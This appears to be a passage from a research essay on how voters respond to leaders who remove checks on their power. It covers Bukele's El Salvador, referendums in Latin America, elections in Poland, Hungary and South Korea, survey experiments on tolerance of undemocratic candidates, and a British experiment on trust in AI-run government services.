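Nayib Bukele, president of El Salvador since June 2019, has removed the main checks on his power without holding a referendum on any of them. In February 2021 his party, Nuevas Ideas, won two thirds of the seats in the legislature. On its first day, 1 May, the new legislature dismissed and immediately replaced the attorney general and all five judges of the constitutional chamber, the part of the supreme court that can strike down laws. In September the new judges ruled that a president could run for a second consecutive term, although the constitution forbade it. Bukele won that term in February 2024 with about 85% of the vote.

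El Salvador has been under a state of exception, which suspends constitutional guarantees, since March 2022. President Bukele asked for it after more than 80 murders in three days. The Salvadoran news site El Faro reported that the killings followed the collapse of a secret pact between the government and the gangs. The legislature has renewed the measure every month since. By June 2026 the authorities had arrested more than 92,480 people, or about one Salvadoran in 65, and more than 530 people had died in state custody, according to ABC Color's *Los salvadoreños califican al presidente Bukele con una nota de 8,24* (2026).

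In July 2025 El Salvador's legislature voted 57 to 3 to abolish presidential term limits. It also lengthened the term to six years and moved the next presidential election from 2029 to 2027. The old rules required the legislature chosen at the next election to ratify such a change. Bukele's party had already removed that requirement, so voters had no say before the limits ended.

Over the same years, the official murder rate fell from over 100 per 100,000 people in 2015 to under 40 in 2019, 18 in 2021 and 1.9 in 2024. The government does not count suspects killed by the police, which makes the recent rates look lower, but Salvadorans do say the country is safer. Méndez's *Aprobación al Gobierno y confianza en la seguridad contrastan con el malestar* reports a survey by Iudop, the polling institute of a Jesuit university, in which 82% said crime was falling in 2025 and under 5% had been victims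 of it.

El Salvador's judges were dismissed in 2021, before the state of exception began in 2022. Most of the fall in homicides since 2015 also came before it. These dates make it harder to argue that Salvadorans accepted the dismissals in exchange for safety. Voters may have forgiven the dismissals later because of what the arrests achieved, but they could not have had those results in mind in 2021.

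Nayib Bukele's most recent approval rating is 88.1%, from a telephone poll of 1,200 people in November 2026 by LPG Datos, the research unit of a Salvadoran newspaper. Infobae's *El 88.1% de los salvadoreños respalda a Nayib Bukele* (2026) compares this with 85.5% in May and 91.9% in January. Diario El Mundo's *Bukele aprobado por el 94 % de la población* (2026) reports that another firm, CID Gallup, found 94% approval in late October. That poll had only 600 respondents and took place during a military operation to rescue four Salvadoran soldiers missing in Haiti, which may have raised support for the president.

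Some pollsters find lower figures. In April 2026, CB Global Data found that 70.1% of Salvadorans had a positive image of Bukele, while CID Gallup put the figure at 93% the next month, according to Infobae's *87% de los salvadoreños siente orgullo por el presidente Bukele, dice encuesta* (2026). The 23-point gap is far too large to be sampling error, so the firms' methods or samples must differ in some important way. In both polls, a large majority views Bukele favourably.

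### Why do so many Salvadorans approve?

The reasons people give are mostly about security. In the November poll, 86.5% of the answers about Bukele's main achievement concerned it. Economic problems have since replaced violence as the country's main worry, and about 71% of people named one in Iudop's survey of May 2026, yet his approval has stayed above 85%. If people put up with Bukele because they feared crime, his approval should have dropped as that fear receded. Gratitude for the decline in crime explains his approval better, perhaps along with a fear that the gangs would return if he left.

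The state of exception cannot be the whole explanation either. Bukele's approval was highest in 2020, before it began, when it averaged 92.5%, according to Swissinfo's *La aprobación de Bukele llegó al 91,9 % en 2025* (2026). The murder rate had already fallen by then, but the country was also in a pandemic, and he had recently beaten the two parties that had alternated in power for thirty years. Those parties have not recovered. ABC Color's *El 60 % de salvadoreños cree que Bukele es el mejor candidato* (2026) reports that when LPG Datos asked in November who would make the best president, 60.4% chose Bukele and 2.2% chose his nearest rival.

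Few Salvadorans think that the rich have bought President Bukele. In December 2025, CID Gallup found that 60% thought he governed for everyone, 20% for the poorest and 13% for the richest, according to Día Día News' *El presidente Bukele cierra 2025 con 90 % de aprobación* (2025). This fits the bribery model, but voters in that model want redistribution, while Salvadorans praise Bukele for safety.

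Salvadorans can approve of Bukele without approving of everything he has done. Canal 12's *Costo de la vida continúa preocupando a los salvadoreños* reports that 87% of people told CID Gallup in September 2026 that they wanted the state of exception to continue. Amaya's *Encuesta del IUDOP revela que la economía es el principal problema* gives a lower figure from Iudop's May poll, 68.9%, with 28.6% saying that the country needed a different approach, some of them because the police were arresting innocent people. Even the higher figure is weak evidence of what people think about checks, because someone can favour mass arrests and still want a court that could release the innocent.

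Iudop also asked whom legislators represent. The most common answer, at 32%, was Bukele, and only 22.6% said the whole population. Many Salvadorans evidently know that the legislature does not act independently of him, so a lack of awareness can't explain their acceptance.

Some of the approval may be insincere. In *Encuestas de opinión bajo el bombardeo mediático y el estado de excepción*, Alfaro cites an Iudop survey in which 57.9% of Salvadorans thought they could be persecuted for criticising Bukele. He concludes that polls in El Salvador measure the climate of fear rather than the popular will. The figure is a good reason for caution, but people elsewhere also worry about speaking up. In Costa Rica, a long-established democracy, 53% of people said in a university survey that publicly voicing opinions about the country's problems could have negative consequences for them, according to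 Diario Extra's *Ciudadanía Costarricense*. The Salvadoran figure is more alarming because "negative consequences" might mean something much milder than persecution, such as a dispute with an employer.

Fear could be hiding a majority against Bukele only if more than two in five of the people who say they approve of him were lying. That seems unlikely, because Salvadorans do give pollsters answers that reflect badly on him. In May, only 46.6% told LPG Datos that he was keeping his promises, and nine in ten told Iudop that the economy had stagnated or got worse in 2025. But complaining about prices is safer than rejecting the president, and people become more guarded when a question is about voting. In November, 3.2% gave no answer about his performance, while 15.4% gave none about the best candidate. *Bukele's Party Holds 55% in Salvadoran Poll* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that 41.2% named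 no party. Many of these people may be undecided. Only methods that hide each person's answer from the interviewer could show how many are afraid.

Bukele's results probably explain most of his approval, and his rivals' weakness helps. Fear also raises his ratings, by an unknown amount. Nobody knows how his support would change if the murder rate rose again. He faces his next election on 28 February 2027, and few people could now stop him from staying in office if he lost.

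### Referendums that presidents lost

In February 2016, Bolivians voted 51% to 49% against letting Morales run for a fourth term. He had won the presidency with 61% of the vote in October 2014, so a good number of his own supporters must have wanted him to leave when his term ended. This is the clearest case of voters judging a leader separately from a limit on him.

Morales ran again even though voters had kept the term limit in the referendum. The constitutional tribunal, which should have enforced the limit, allowed this in November 2017 by ruling that term limits violated his human rights. He claimed victory in the October 2019 election but resigned within weeks, after accusations of fraud, mass protests and a call from the head of the army for him to step down.

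Ecuador's 2025 referendum is a better comparison with El Salvador, because the president campaigned mainly on crime. Daniel Noboa, who had won re-election in April, said that the 2008 constitution prevented him from fighting organised crime. The constitutional court had blocked several of his measures, including surveillance without a warrant. On 16 November he asked voters to call a convention to replace the constitution, allow foreign military bases, end public funding of political parties and cut the legislature from 151 members to 73.

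Voters rejected all four proposals. TRT Español's *Ecuador dice “no” al referendo de Noboa* gives the votes against as 62% on the convention, 60% on the bases, 58% on party funding and 53% on the size of the legislature. Polls had predicted a comfortable win for Noboa, according to Radio UChile's *Ecuador* (2025). This is a reason to be cautious about surveys of what voters would accept.

Ecuadorians had good reason to fear violent crime. The murder rate in 2024 was 39 per 100,000, the highest in Latin America, and Radio UChile's *El duro revés de Noboa* (2025) projected about 52 for 2025. But the violence had worsened during Noboa's two years in office, despite soldiers on the streets and repeated states of exception. Unlike Bukele, he could not point to a fall in murders when he asked for more power.

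The wording may also have hurt Noboa. In April 2024 Ecuadorians approved nine of his proposals on security and justice and rejected two on other subjects, according to *Une claque retentissante pour Noboa et son « boss »*, an article on the left-wing French site Le Grand Soir. Those nine proposals named particular powers, whereas a convention could have written anything. But 19 months of further violence separate the two votes, so the wording is not the only thing that changed.

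Correa said that Ecuadorians had now approved his constitution twice, according to TRT World's *Measure to allow return of foreign military bases in Ecuador fails*. The constitution had strengthened the president in 2008, but by 2025, when voters chose to keep it, its court was restraining a different president. Pressure on the opposition continued after the referendum. By the local elections of November 2026, Correa's movement was temporarily suspended and could compete only through alliances with other groups, according to Xinhua's *Cierran mesas de votación en elecciones seccionales de Ecuador* (2026). The authorities had also disqualified candidates from several parties and detained mayors who were seeking re-election, amid corruption investigations, some of which may be justified.

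### Governments that lost office

Voters can also restore limits by replacing the people who removed them. After coming to power in Poland in 2015, the Law and Justice party took control of the constitutional tribunal and the body that nominates judges. In the October 2023 election, which had a turnout of 74%, it came first with 35% of the vote, but three opposition alliances together won 248 of the 460 seats and formed a government. The new government then struggled to undo the changes to the courts because the president, an ally of Law and Justice, could veto its laws, and it was 28 seats short of the three fifths needed to override him.

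Hungary's opposition won more decisively. Viktor Orbán governed for 16 years and used a two-thirds majority to write a new constitution in 2011, without a referendum. On 12 April 2026 he lost to Tisza, a centre-right party led by Péter Magyar, and conceded the same night. People's Daily's *Hungary's Tisza party wins parliamentary elections, defeating Orban's ruling coalition* (2026) gives a preliminary result of 53% of the vote and 138 of the 199 seats. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), a briefing from the campaign group D-Hub, gives later figures of 55.3% and 141 seats. Both seat counts exceed the two thirds Tisza needed to amend the constitution. According to Bluewin's *Magyar's party gets two-thirds majority* (2026), the constitutional court could have blocked Tisza's reforms if the party had won a smaller majority.

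It is unclear how many Hungarians voted for Tisza to support checks and balances. The party campaigned on corruption and the rule of law, but D-Hub attributes much of its success to a focus on everyday economic concerns. Magyar then demanded that the president, the heads of the judicial bodies and the chief prosecutor resign, and said his government would remove them if they refused, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Tisza Party Secures Two-Thirds Majority, Fidesz–KDNP to Continue in Opposition* (2026). Removing a former leader's loyalists can look much like installing a new leader's, so Hungarians have to judge whether the government has another motive for a reform that a sincere government might also choose. Chiopris and colleagues modelled this problem.

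South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law without a public vote late on 3 December 2024, complaining that the opposition had paralysed the government through the legislature. This was an attempt at what Bermeo calls an executive coup. Crowds gathered outside the legislature while members climbed its fences, and less than three hours after the declaration the members voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. They impeached Yoon on 14 December, when 75% of the public supported impeachment in a Gallup Korea poll, and the constitutional court removed him unanimously in April 2025. His party's candidate, who had opposed the impeachment, still won 41% of the vote in the presidential election that June. Many of those voters may have disliked the opposition more than they disliked martial law.

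### What the cases have in common

The table lists eight referendums on enlarging a president's powers or his time in office, along with how long he had governed.

| Referendum | Proposal | Result | Time in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, December 1999 | New constitution | 72% for | 10 months |
| Ecuador, April 2007 | Convention to write a constitution | 82% for | 3 months |
| Venezuela, December 2007 | Wider powers and no presidential term limit | 51% against | Almost 9 years |
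| Ecuador, September 2008 | New constitution | 64% for | 20 months |
| Bolivia, January 2009 | New constitution | 61% for | 3 years |
| Venezuela, February 2009 | No term limits for any elected office | 55% for | 10 years |
| Bolivia, February 2016 | Another term for Morales | 51% against | 10 years |
| Ecuador, November 2025 | Convention to write a constitution | 62% against | 2 years |

Presidents in their first three years won four of their five referendums, while those who had governed for almost nine years or more won one of three. Distrust of elites may be part of the reason. Correa and Noboa asked Ecuadorians much the same question, but Correa was a newcomer attacking the parties and the banks, whereas Noboa was a rich man already in power. An outsider can present checks as serving a corrupt elite, but after a decade in office he is part of the elite. Magyar could therefore use the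 same anger against Orbán.

Wording seems to matter, but not in a consistent direction. Chávez lost in 2007 with a long package of changes that would have ended term limits only for the president. He won 14 months later with a single question that also ended them for governors and mayors, which gave other politicians a reason to support it. Morales also asked a single question, but he lost.

Voters in countries with weak institutions were not reliably more willing to give up checks, since Bolivians and Ecuadorians both refused. Institutional strength made more difference to whether limits were enforced afterwards. South Korea's court and legislature enforced the limits on Yoon within months, while Bolivia's tribunal let Morales run again despite a term limit that voters had just upheld.

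These comparisons can only suggest causes. There are almost as many possible explanations as there are cases, and it is easy to find an explanation that fits results already known. Presidents also choose when to call a referendum and usually do so when they expect to win, so the list leaves out leaders who wanted more power but decided against holding a vote. The cases are not independent either. Noboa publicised his new prison with photographs of shaven-headed inmates that recalled Bukele's, and voters in one country can see how an experiment in another turned out.

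All of these governments depended on human judges, officials, police and soldiers, some of whom could refuse to cooperate, and none ran on advanced AI. When South Korea's constitutional court removed Yoon, it said the legislature had been able to end martial law quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

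## Experiments and surveys on voters' tolerance of unchecked leaders

Some Ecuadorians who voted against Noboa's convention in 2025 presumably wanted to keep the constitution, and others were tired of Noboa, but the result can't show how many voted for each reason. Survey experiments can separate the two motives. They also avoid the problem with asking people directly whether they value democracy. *Democracy in America?* (Graham and Svolik 2020) reports that more than 85% of Americans agree that democracy is better than any other form of government. People can agree with that without giving anything up, so Graham and Svolik studied what Americans would give up for democracy.

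### What an undemocratic candidate loses

Graham and Svolik surveyed 1,691 American voters in two waves in August and September 2018. In the first wave, respondents rated policies on income tax, school funding, immigration and marijuana, and said which political practices they considered undemocratic. One to three weeks later, they made 16 choices, each between two candidates for a state legislature. Each candidate had a randomly chosen age, gender, race, profession, level of experience and party, along with one economic and one social policy.

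Eleven of the choices made up the main experiment. In seven, one candidate had also taken a position that violates a democratic principle. Some of these candidates said that a governor of their own party should rule by executive order if the other party's legislators would not cooperate, or should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges the other party had appointed. Others wanted to close polling stations in their opponents' areas, redraw districts to gain seats, ban rallies or prosecute journalists. Their rivals had done something routine, such as serving on the committee that sets the legislature's schedule. In the other four choices, both candidates had routine records, which gave the researchers a baseline.

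An undemocratic position cut a candidate's share of the vote from 50% to 38.3%, a loss of 11.7 percentage points. Ruling by executive order, the violation closest to what the hypothetical president wants, drew one of the smallest penalties, at 10.5 points. The penalty was 14.1 points for ignoring court rulings and 16.1 for prosecuting journalists. Respondents punished candidates more heavily for a conviction for underpaying income tax or for reports of extramarital affairs. The vast majority had recognised the practices as undemocratic in the first wave, so ignorance doesn't explain this leniency.

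Graham and Svolik expected a limited penalty, and they use a simple model to explain why. A voter's satisfaction with a candidate is

u = −Σ αₖ(xₖ − cₖ)² − δM

where xₖ is the voter's favourite policy on issue k, cₖ is the candidate's policy and αₖ is how much the voter cares about the issue. M is 1 if the candidate has taken an undemocratic position and 0 otherwise, and δ is how much the voter minds. Suppose there is one issue, and candidate 1, who stands to the right of candidate 2, has taken an undemocratic position. A voter still chooses him if

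x > (c₁ + c₂)/2 + δ/(2α(c₁ − c₂))

If nobody minded the violation, the vote would split at the midpoint between the two candidates. The last term measures how far the split moves from that midpoint, and therefore how many people abandon a candidate whose policies they prefer. This term gets smaller as the candidates get further apart.

In an invented example, voters are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 10, with α = 1 and δ = 4. If the candidates stand at 4 and 6, the undemocratic candidate at 6 loses the voters between 5 and 6, or 10% of the electorate. If they stand at 2 and 8, the undemocratic candidate at 8 loses only the voters between 5 and 5.33, or about 3%. Voters mind the violation just as much in both elections, but in the second they would have to accept a much worse policy to punish it. The penalty also falls if voters move away from the middle of the scale, because fewer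 of them are close to indifferent.

The experimental results follow this pattern. The undemocratic candidate lost 15.9 points when the two candidates had the same policies, or policy differences that cancelled out, and far less when their policies were as far apart as possible. He lost 12.9 points among respondents who had little preference between the candidates' policies. Among those with the strongest preference, he lost 3.0 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

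### How party loyalty shrinks the penalty

When the two candidates came from different parties and neither took an undemocratic position, 63.1% of respondents chose their own party's candidate. That share fell to 54.8% when their own party's candidate took an undemocratic position, a loss of 13.1% of his supporters. When the other party's candidate took one instead, his share fell from 37.0% to 24.4%, a loss of 34.1% of his supporters. Democrats and Republicans applied this double standard about equally.

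Part of the difference probably arises because voters who have already crossed party lines for a candidate are only weakly attached to him. Graham and Svolik therefore estimated the bias within their model, which holds policy differences constant. They multiply δ by (1 − π) when the candidate is from the voter's own party. A voter with π = 0 applies the same standard to both parties, and a voter with π = 1 minds only the other party's violations. They estimate π at 0.48, which means that Americans in the experiment minded a violation about half as much when their own party committed it.

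Only independents who leaned towards a party abandoned its undemocratic candidates in large enough numbers to defeat them. People who called themselves Democrats or Republicans split about evenly between abandoning their party's candidate and staying, and most strong partisans stayed.

The penalty for undemocratic candidates was slightly larger, at 13.3 points, in contests within a party, where voters can reject such a candidate without helping the other party. This may not make party primaries a better safeguard, because Democrats punished a Republican's violations most severely, and most states do not let them vote in a Republican primary.

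### From invented candidates to real elections

Graham and Svolik randomly assigned each candidate's party and policies independently of each other. As a result, many Democratic candidates held conservative views and many Republican candidates held liberal ones. A voter who disliked what a candidate had said about the courts could therefore easily switch to an opponent with similar policies, which real elections seldom allow. To see how much this mattered, Graham and Svolik discarded the least realistic contests in stages.

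| Contests counted | Points lost | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11.7 | 10.0 to 13.5 |
| One Democrat against one Republican | 10.4 | 8.1 to 12.7 |
| The two also differ on policy | 7.3 | 4.3 to 10.4 |
| The Republican is also to the right on both policies | 3.5 | −2.6 to 9.5 |

Graham and Svolik emphasize the 3.5 points in the last row. The steady decline supports their argument, but that figure is very uncertain. The data are compatible with no penalty in realistic contests, and also with one nearly as large as the penalty in the whole experiment.

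If the true figure is 3.5 points, the margin between the candidates changes by about 7 points, because each vote that one loses goes to the other. Only 5.1% of US House districts had a smaller margin in 2016, and 15.2% did in 2018. Most House members from their district's majority party could therefore violate a democratic principle and keep their seats. A president in a close national race has less protection, because 3.5 points could easily decide the result.

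Graham and Svolik also studied a real election. The day before Montana's 2017 special election for its House seat, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter from The Guardian. Election officials had already received more than nine in ten absentee ballots, so few absentee voters could react to the assault. Graham and Svolik used 87 precincts that counted absentee and election-day votes separately, and compared how the Republican vote had changed in each group since November 2016. Gianforte lost about 3.6% of the election-day vote because of the assault, but he still won the election.

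The estimates imply that Gianforte lost about 8 points among election-day voters in an evenly divided precinct, and none in a precinct where Republicans had won about three quarters of the vote. Real voters thus behaved like the survey respondents. But his crime, assaulting a reporter in anger, did not remove a check on anyone's power, and voters had less than a day to hear about it.

An experiment with invented candidates is useful for testing whether a violation loses a candidate votes and which voters forgive it, but it is much less reliable for predicting how many votes a particular leader would lose. Respondents saw the violation stated plainly in a short list, whereas real voters may never hear of it, or may first hear of it from a party that excuses it. This probably makes the experimental penalty too large. On the other hand, the candidates were running for state legislatures and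 endorsed limited abuses, which Graham and Svolik chose to resemble gradual backsliding. A president who asked to escape the legislature and the courts altogether might alarm more people. Some of his supporters might also stay at home, which a forced choice between two candidates would miss. When Graham and Svolik asked about turnout, respondents with a stronger preference for an undemocratic candidate were more likely to say they would abstain.

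### Does competence excuse undemocratic conduct?

Advanced AI might make a government better at its work, so it matters whether voters tolerate more undemocratic behavior from a leader who gets results. *Does Competence Make Citizens Tolerate Undemocratic Behavior?* (Frederiksen 2022) tested this with conjoint experiments in Mexico, South Korea, the Czech Republic, Britain and the United States. The candidates differed in whether they had a reputation for competence and whether they had behaved undemocratically.

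Competent candidates did better in these experiments and undemocratic ones did worse. Competence did not soften the penalty for undemocratic behaviour, although Frederiksen had expected it to. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ordinary candidate wins 50% of the vote, that competence adds 8 points and that an undemocratic act subtracts 10. A competent candidate who commits the act then wins 48%, and an ordinary one 40%. Both lose 10 points, but the competent candidate still has a better chance of winning.

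Brailey, Hepplewhite and Moser re-analysed Frederiksen's data. They reproduced his results both with his own code and with code they wrote from scratch. The results also held under other statistical specifications and in checks on how long respondents took to complete the survey. This is good evidence that he made no calculation errors, but it does not show that a new sample of voters would respond the same way.

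If the finding carries over to a government that uses AI, better public services would win the leader votes without making citizens any less opposed to removing checks. The leader could then lose votes for removing checks and still win an election that a less capable leader would have lost. But Frederiksen's candidates had personal reputations, whereas citizens might credit faster hospitals to the software or the officials who run it, and expect the opposition to do as well with the same systems. In that case the leader would gain few votes to offset the ones lost.

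Singer (2018), in *Delegating Away Democracy*, argues that citizens give more freedom to a president who shares their aims and seems able to achieve them, somewhat as an employer does with a trusted manager. In Latin American surveys, people who had voted for the governing party or thought the economy was strong were more willing to let the president bypass the legislature and the courts, and to restrict critics and opposition parties. These same people said they liked democracy and opposed coups, so a survey that asked only about democracy in general would have counted them as its defenders. An earlier working paper of the same title, covering 18 countries between 2006 and 2012, found that government voters were particularly intolerant of opposition where party systems were polarised.

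Singer and Frederiksen agree that a successful leader who breaks the rules will have more support than an unsuccessful one who does the same, but they disagree about why. In Graham and Svolik's model, Frederiksen's result means that competence makes a candidate more appealing without changing δ, the voter's dislike of the violation. Singer's argument implies that δ itself falls when people are satisfied. If he is right, a run of good years would both weaken and outweigh voters' objection to unchecked power.

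Frederiksen assigned competence to candidates at random, so differences among his respondents cannot explain why they judged competent and incompetent candidates differently. Singer's respondents judged their own country's economy, and people who like a president tend both to see a stronger economy and to trust him with more power, so liking the president might explain both answers. But Singer asked about governments that people had lived under for years, and a line in a candidate's profile may not be an adequate substitute for that experience. A Salvadoran who can walk home safely for the first time since childhood has learned something about Bukele that no profile could convey. Frederiksen's experiments are the better guide to how voters choose between unfamiliar candidates, while Singer's surveys are closer to the case of an incumbent whose programme has visibly worked.

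### Voters who see no violation

Graham and Svolik assume that voters who back an undemocratic candidate know the candidate is undemocratic and accept this to get the policies they want. In *Rationalizing Democracy*, Krishnarajan (2023) proposes that many voters never face this trade-off because they persuade themselves that the candidate is not undemocratic.

A voter who wants more deportations might learn that the president has ignored a court order stopping them. She could conclude that he broke a democratic rule and support him anyway, or she could conclude that unelected judges were thwarting the people and that the president, not the court, was acting democratically. Krishnarajan tested for this second reaction in survey experiments in the United States and 22 other democracies. People found reasons to call undemocratic behaviour democratic when it served policies they wanted. They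 also tended to see lawful behaviour as undemocratic when it advanced policies they disliked.

In the model, such a voter may care a great deal about democracy (a high δ) but set M to zero when her own side is responsible. This could also explain some of the partisan bias that Graham and Svolik measured, since a voter who sees no violation has nothing to punish. Their respondents recognised the practices as undemocratic in the first wave, but at that point they had no candidate to defend.

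Which account is right affects what could change voters' minds. A voter who knowingly trades democracy for policy might switch to an opponent with better policies. She might also change her mind if the president went further, for example from ignoring one court order to closing the court. A voter who has redefined democracy doesn't think she is giving any of it up, and warnings that the president threatens democracy may persuade her only that the people giving them are biased. Chávez and Correa both offered their supporters such a redefinition when they described the old institutions as belonging to an oligarchy.

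### Presidential power in the United States

American research on executive orders is closer to the hypothetical president's request than a contest between state legislators is, because it concerns the office that would hold the power. For *Unilateral Powers, Public Opinion, and the Presidency*, Reeves and Rogowski told respondents to think of the office, not any particular president, and asked whether a president should have the right to enact policies without a vote in Congress. In four national surveys between November 2013 and January 2015, between 23.2% and 27.7% agreed. Only slightly more would let a president appoint judges without the Senate's consent.

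Respondents who believed strongly in the rule of law were more opposed to unilateral power, and those who approved of Barack Obama, the president at the time, were less opposed. Support for unilateral power also rose substantially when the question concerned national security or a Congress unwilling to act. A president who wanted fewer checks could therefore gain support by citing an emergency or obstruction, which is roughly how Noboa and Yoon justified their actions.

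Approval of the president is also linked to support for a wider set of powers. Reeves and Rogowski, in *Public Opinion Toward Presidential Power*, found that people who rated Obama more highly were significantly more supportive of presidential powers. The six powers they asked about, listed by the blog Hot Air (2019), range from the veto, which the US Constitution already gives the president, to keeping information from Congress and controlling the military alone. Respondents split less along party lines over these powers than over Obama himself, which suggests that many were judging the office as well as the man. The link with approval is only a correlation. Some people may have liked Obama because he was willing to act alone, a possibility that Reeves and Rogowski think unlikely but did not test.

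Experiments avoid that difficulty. Reeves and Rogowski (2018) varied how a president had achieved a policy, and respondents judged him more harshly when he had acted alone than when Congress had passed a law. The difference was largest among people who shared his goals. This finding is compatible with the loyalty of Graham and Svolik's partisans. People who oppose a policy probably think badly of the president however he enacts it, so only his supporters' opinion of him has much room to fall, and they can think less of him and still vote for him.

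Presidents often cannot get a law passed, so it may be fairer to compare acting alone with doing nothing. *Unilateral Inaction* (2022) made this comparison, again using survey experiments on three policy areas. Respondents rated presidents lower for acting alone than for accepting the status quo, even when they shared the president's view of the policy. This seems to conflict with the laboratory experiment in Uruguay, where gridlock made subjects more willing to hand over power. However, the Uruguayan subjects were choosing a rule in advance, while the Americans were judging a president who had already acted. Gridlock may well make people want a stronger president in principle but still leave them uneasy when he uses the power.

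According to *By All Means*, Americans are more willing to let a president use his powers when most of the public shares his goal, largely regardless of their own party or ideology. A leader who can show that a large majority supports his programme may therefore gain some acceptance even among people who did not vote for him.

All these results come from questions about an unnamed president or one already in office. In 2024, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about the next president before voters had chosen one. Riccardi and Sanders report in *Americans think a president's power should be checked, AP-NORC poll finds* that only about 2 in 10 Americans thought it would be good if the next president could change policy without waiting for Congress or the courts. Nearly 6 in 10 Republicans thought so when the question named Donald Trump as the future president, and about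 4 in 10 Democrats did when it named a re-elected Joe Biden.

The gap arises because people answering the general question have to consider that the other party might win, while people answering the question that names a leader do not. As this would predict, Republican support for rule-bending leaders rose 34 points after the election, Good Authority reported in 2025. But people who support such a leader may not accept everything he might do, since few Americans accepted the specific abuses in YouGov's 2026 survey.

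Survey questions that don't name a leader measure what people think of a power when they don't know who will hold it. This helps in judging whether a constitution has public support over many years. But voters facing an actual proposal to remove checks nearly always know which leader will benefit first. Questions that name the leader are a better guide to these voters' views, and the leader's own supporters are much more likely to favor removing checks when asked this way. Neither kind of question includes what respondents would lose if the leader later proved impossible to remove.

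### Whether the public pushes back

Voters who tolerate a leader's first steps to weaken democracy might still turn against the leader as the damage accumulates. *In the Mood for Democracy?* (Claassen 2023), which corrects and defends an influential analysis Claassen published in 2020, suggests that they do. He combined answers to more than 60 survey questions from over a hundred countries, covering up to 30 years, and compared changes in support for democracy with changes in how democratic each country was. Support fell when democracy advanced and rose when it declined.

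Even taken at face value, the corrected results show a weak reaction. When democracy rises by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies across the data), support falls by 0.061 standard deviations immediately and eventually by 0.088. An equally large fall in democracy would raise support by the same amounts.

The effect came from liberal protections, such as checks on the executive and individual rights, and not from elections. This makes the rise in support harder to interpret. When a leader weakens the courts, people may value democracy more because they see it in danger, or because they like the system better once judges can no longer overrule the majority. The second explanation is close to what Acemoglu and colleagues suggested about Bolivia. Both groups would tell a pollster that they support democracy, though the first might resist the leader and the second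 would be glad of what he had done.

It is uncertain whether public support for democracy rises when democracy erodes and falls when it expands. Hu, Tai and Solt (2024), in *Revisiting the evidence on thermostatic response to democratic change*, repeated the analysis while varying two unavoidable decisions. They changed which answers counted as support, such as calling honest elections "somewhat important", and how to treat people who refused to answer, who may be hiding opposition to democracy in a free country or support for it in a dictatorship. Combining four reasonable options for each decision gave 16 versions of the data. In 11 of them, more democracy led to significantly more support within three decades, and in none did it lead to a significant fall. Hu and colleagues had also found two errors in Claassen's original data. Claassen corrected them and maintains that his conclusions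 stand, but the result depends too much on how researchers code the answers to be relied on as protection against an aggrandising leader.

Reactions to a threat can also depend on party. Niskanen Center's *Does the public respond to threats to democracy* summarises Sara Wallace Goodman's finding that citizens of all parties in the United States and Europe share strong ideas about what a good democratic citizen does. But when she presented them with threats from polarisation and foreign interference, only some partisan groups responded. Neither threat came from an elected leader. If a threat did, that leader's supporters would have even more reason to stay calm.

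Frederiksen has found that citizens of old democracies forgive undemocratic behaviour more readily than citizens of young ones. In an interview with Fossum (2021), he suggests that people in old democracies have built up trust in their politicians and institutions and have no memory of life before democracy to frighten them. People in young democracies are less sure that anyone else will stop an abuse, so they react more strongly themselves. If so, weak institutions might make citizens quicker to object to a leader's first undemocratic steps, even though they also leave citizens fewer ways to stop him.

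## Experiments and surveys on giving AI a part in government

In the experiments on undemocratic leaders, none of the hypothetical candidates had access to AI. Studies of AI in government tell respondents what the software does, but seldom who controls it. These studies can still show whether better services increase trust in a government, and how people react when they can no longer challenge its decisions.

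### A British experiment on tax, benefits and bail

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, surveyed 1,201 people from an online panel in the United Kingdom. The sample resembled the population in sex, age and political affiliation. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, and later dropped three people who failed both attention checks.

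Each respondent read three descriptions of how the country might handle tax returns, welfare claims and bail. For each one, the researchers randomly chose one of five versions. In the human version, officials or judges did the work, often slowly or inconsistently. In the benefits version, an AI system did much of it faster and more consistently. The other three versions repeated these benefits and added a long paragraph about one problem:

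- **Dependence.** In the tax and welfare versions, the state had laid off so many experienced staff that it could barely correct the system's errors or go back to human procedures. In the bail version, judges had lost the habit of forming their own view.
- **Difficulty of appeal.** People who thought a decision was wrong faced a slow and expensive struggle to get a human to review it.
- **Opacity.** The manufacturer would not disclose how the system reached its decisions, so nobody could check whether it was biased.

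After each description, respondents rated four statements from 1 to 7. Two measured trust (e.g. that the government makes "quick and good decisions"), and two measured a feeling of lost control (e.g. that "anonymous forces" make the decisions that affect one's life). Respondents also said whether the state should use more AI, less, or about as much as now.

The benefits version raised average trust by 0.50 points, from 3.21 to 3.71 (95% confidence interval for the gain 0.40 to 0.62). It also raised the feeling of lost control by 0.36 points, from 4.14 to 4.50, although the description was entirely favourable. So AI can make people trust their government more while feeling less in charge of it.

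All three problems reversed the gain in trust and left it below its level in the human version. Overall, trust averaged 3.01, which implies about 2.7 for the three problem versions if the five groups were of equal size. The feeling of lost control rose to 5.36 when appeals were difficult and to 5.43 in the other two cases. The share of respondents above the midpoint of this scale was 45.4% after the human version and 81.6% after the version about dependence. (The paper also gives 45.4% as the share who wanted more AI after the human version, so one of the two figures may be a misprint.) Between 65.6% and 70.5% wanted less AI after reading about a problem.

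Wuttke and colleagues expect a pattern they call "failure by success", in which faster services win trust, the government extends its use of AI, and people then discover the problems and turn against it. This backlash might not restrain the government, because if the dependence scenario is realistic, it would come when the state could no longer run without the AI. Respondents also learned about the problems from a single clear paragraph, whereas a government that controls the AI would have good reason to hide them.

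The sizes of these effects depend heavily on the wording. The human version emphasised delays and inconsistency, so part of the rise in trust may reflect a preference for good service over bad, whether humans or AI provide it. The problem versions described systems that had already gone wrong, in language such as "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". A calmer account of the same risks would probably have had less effect. It is also unclear how people would respond to feeling less in control. Some might defend the courts, while others might turn to a leader who promised to take control back.

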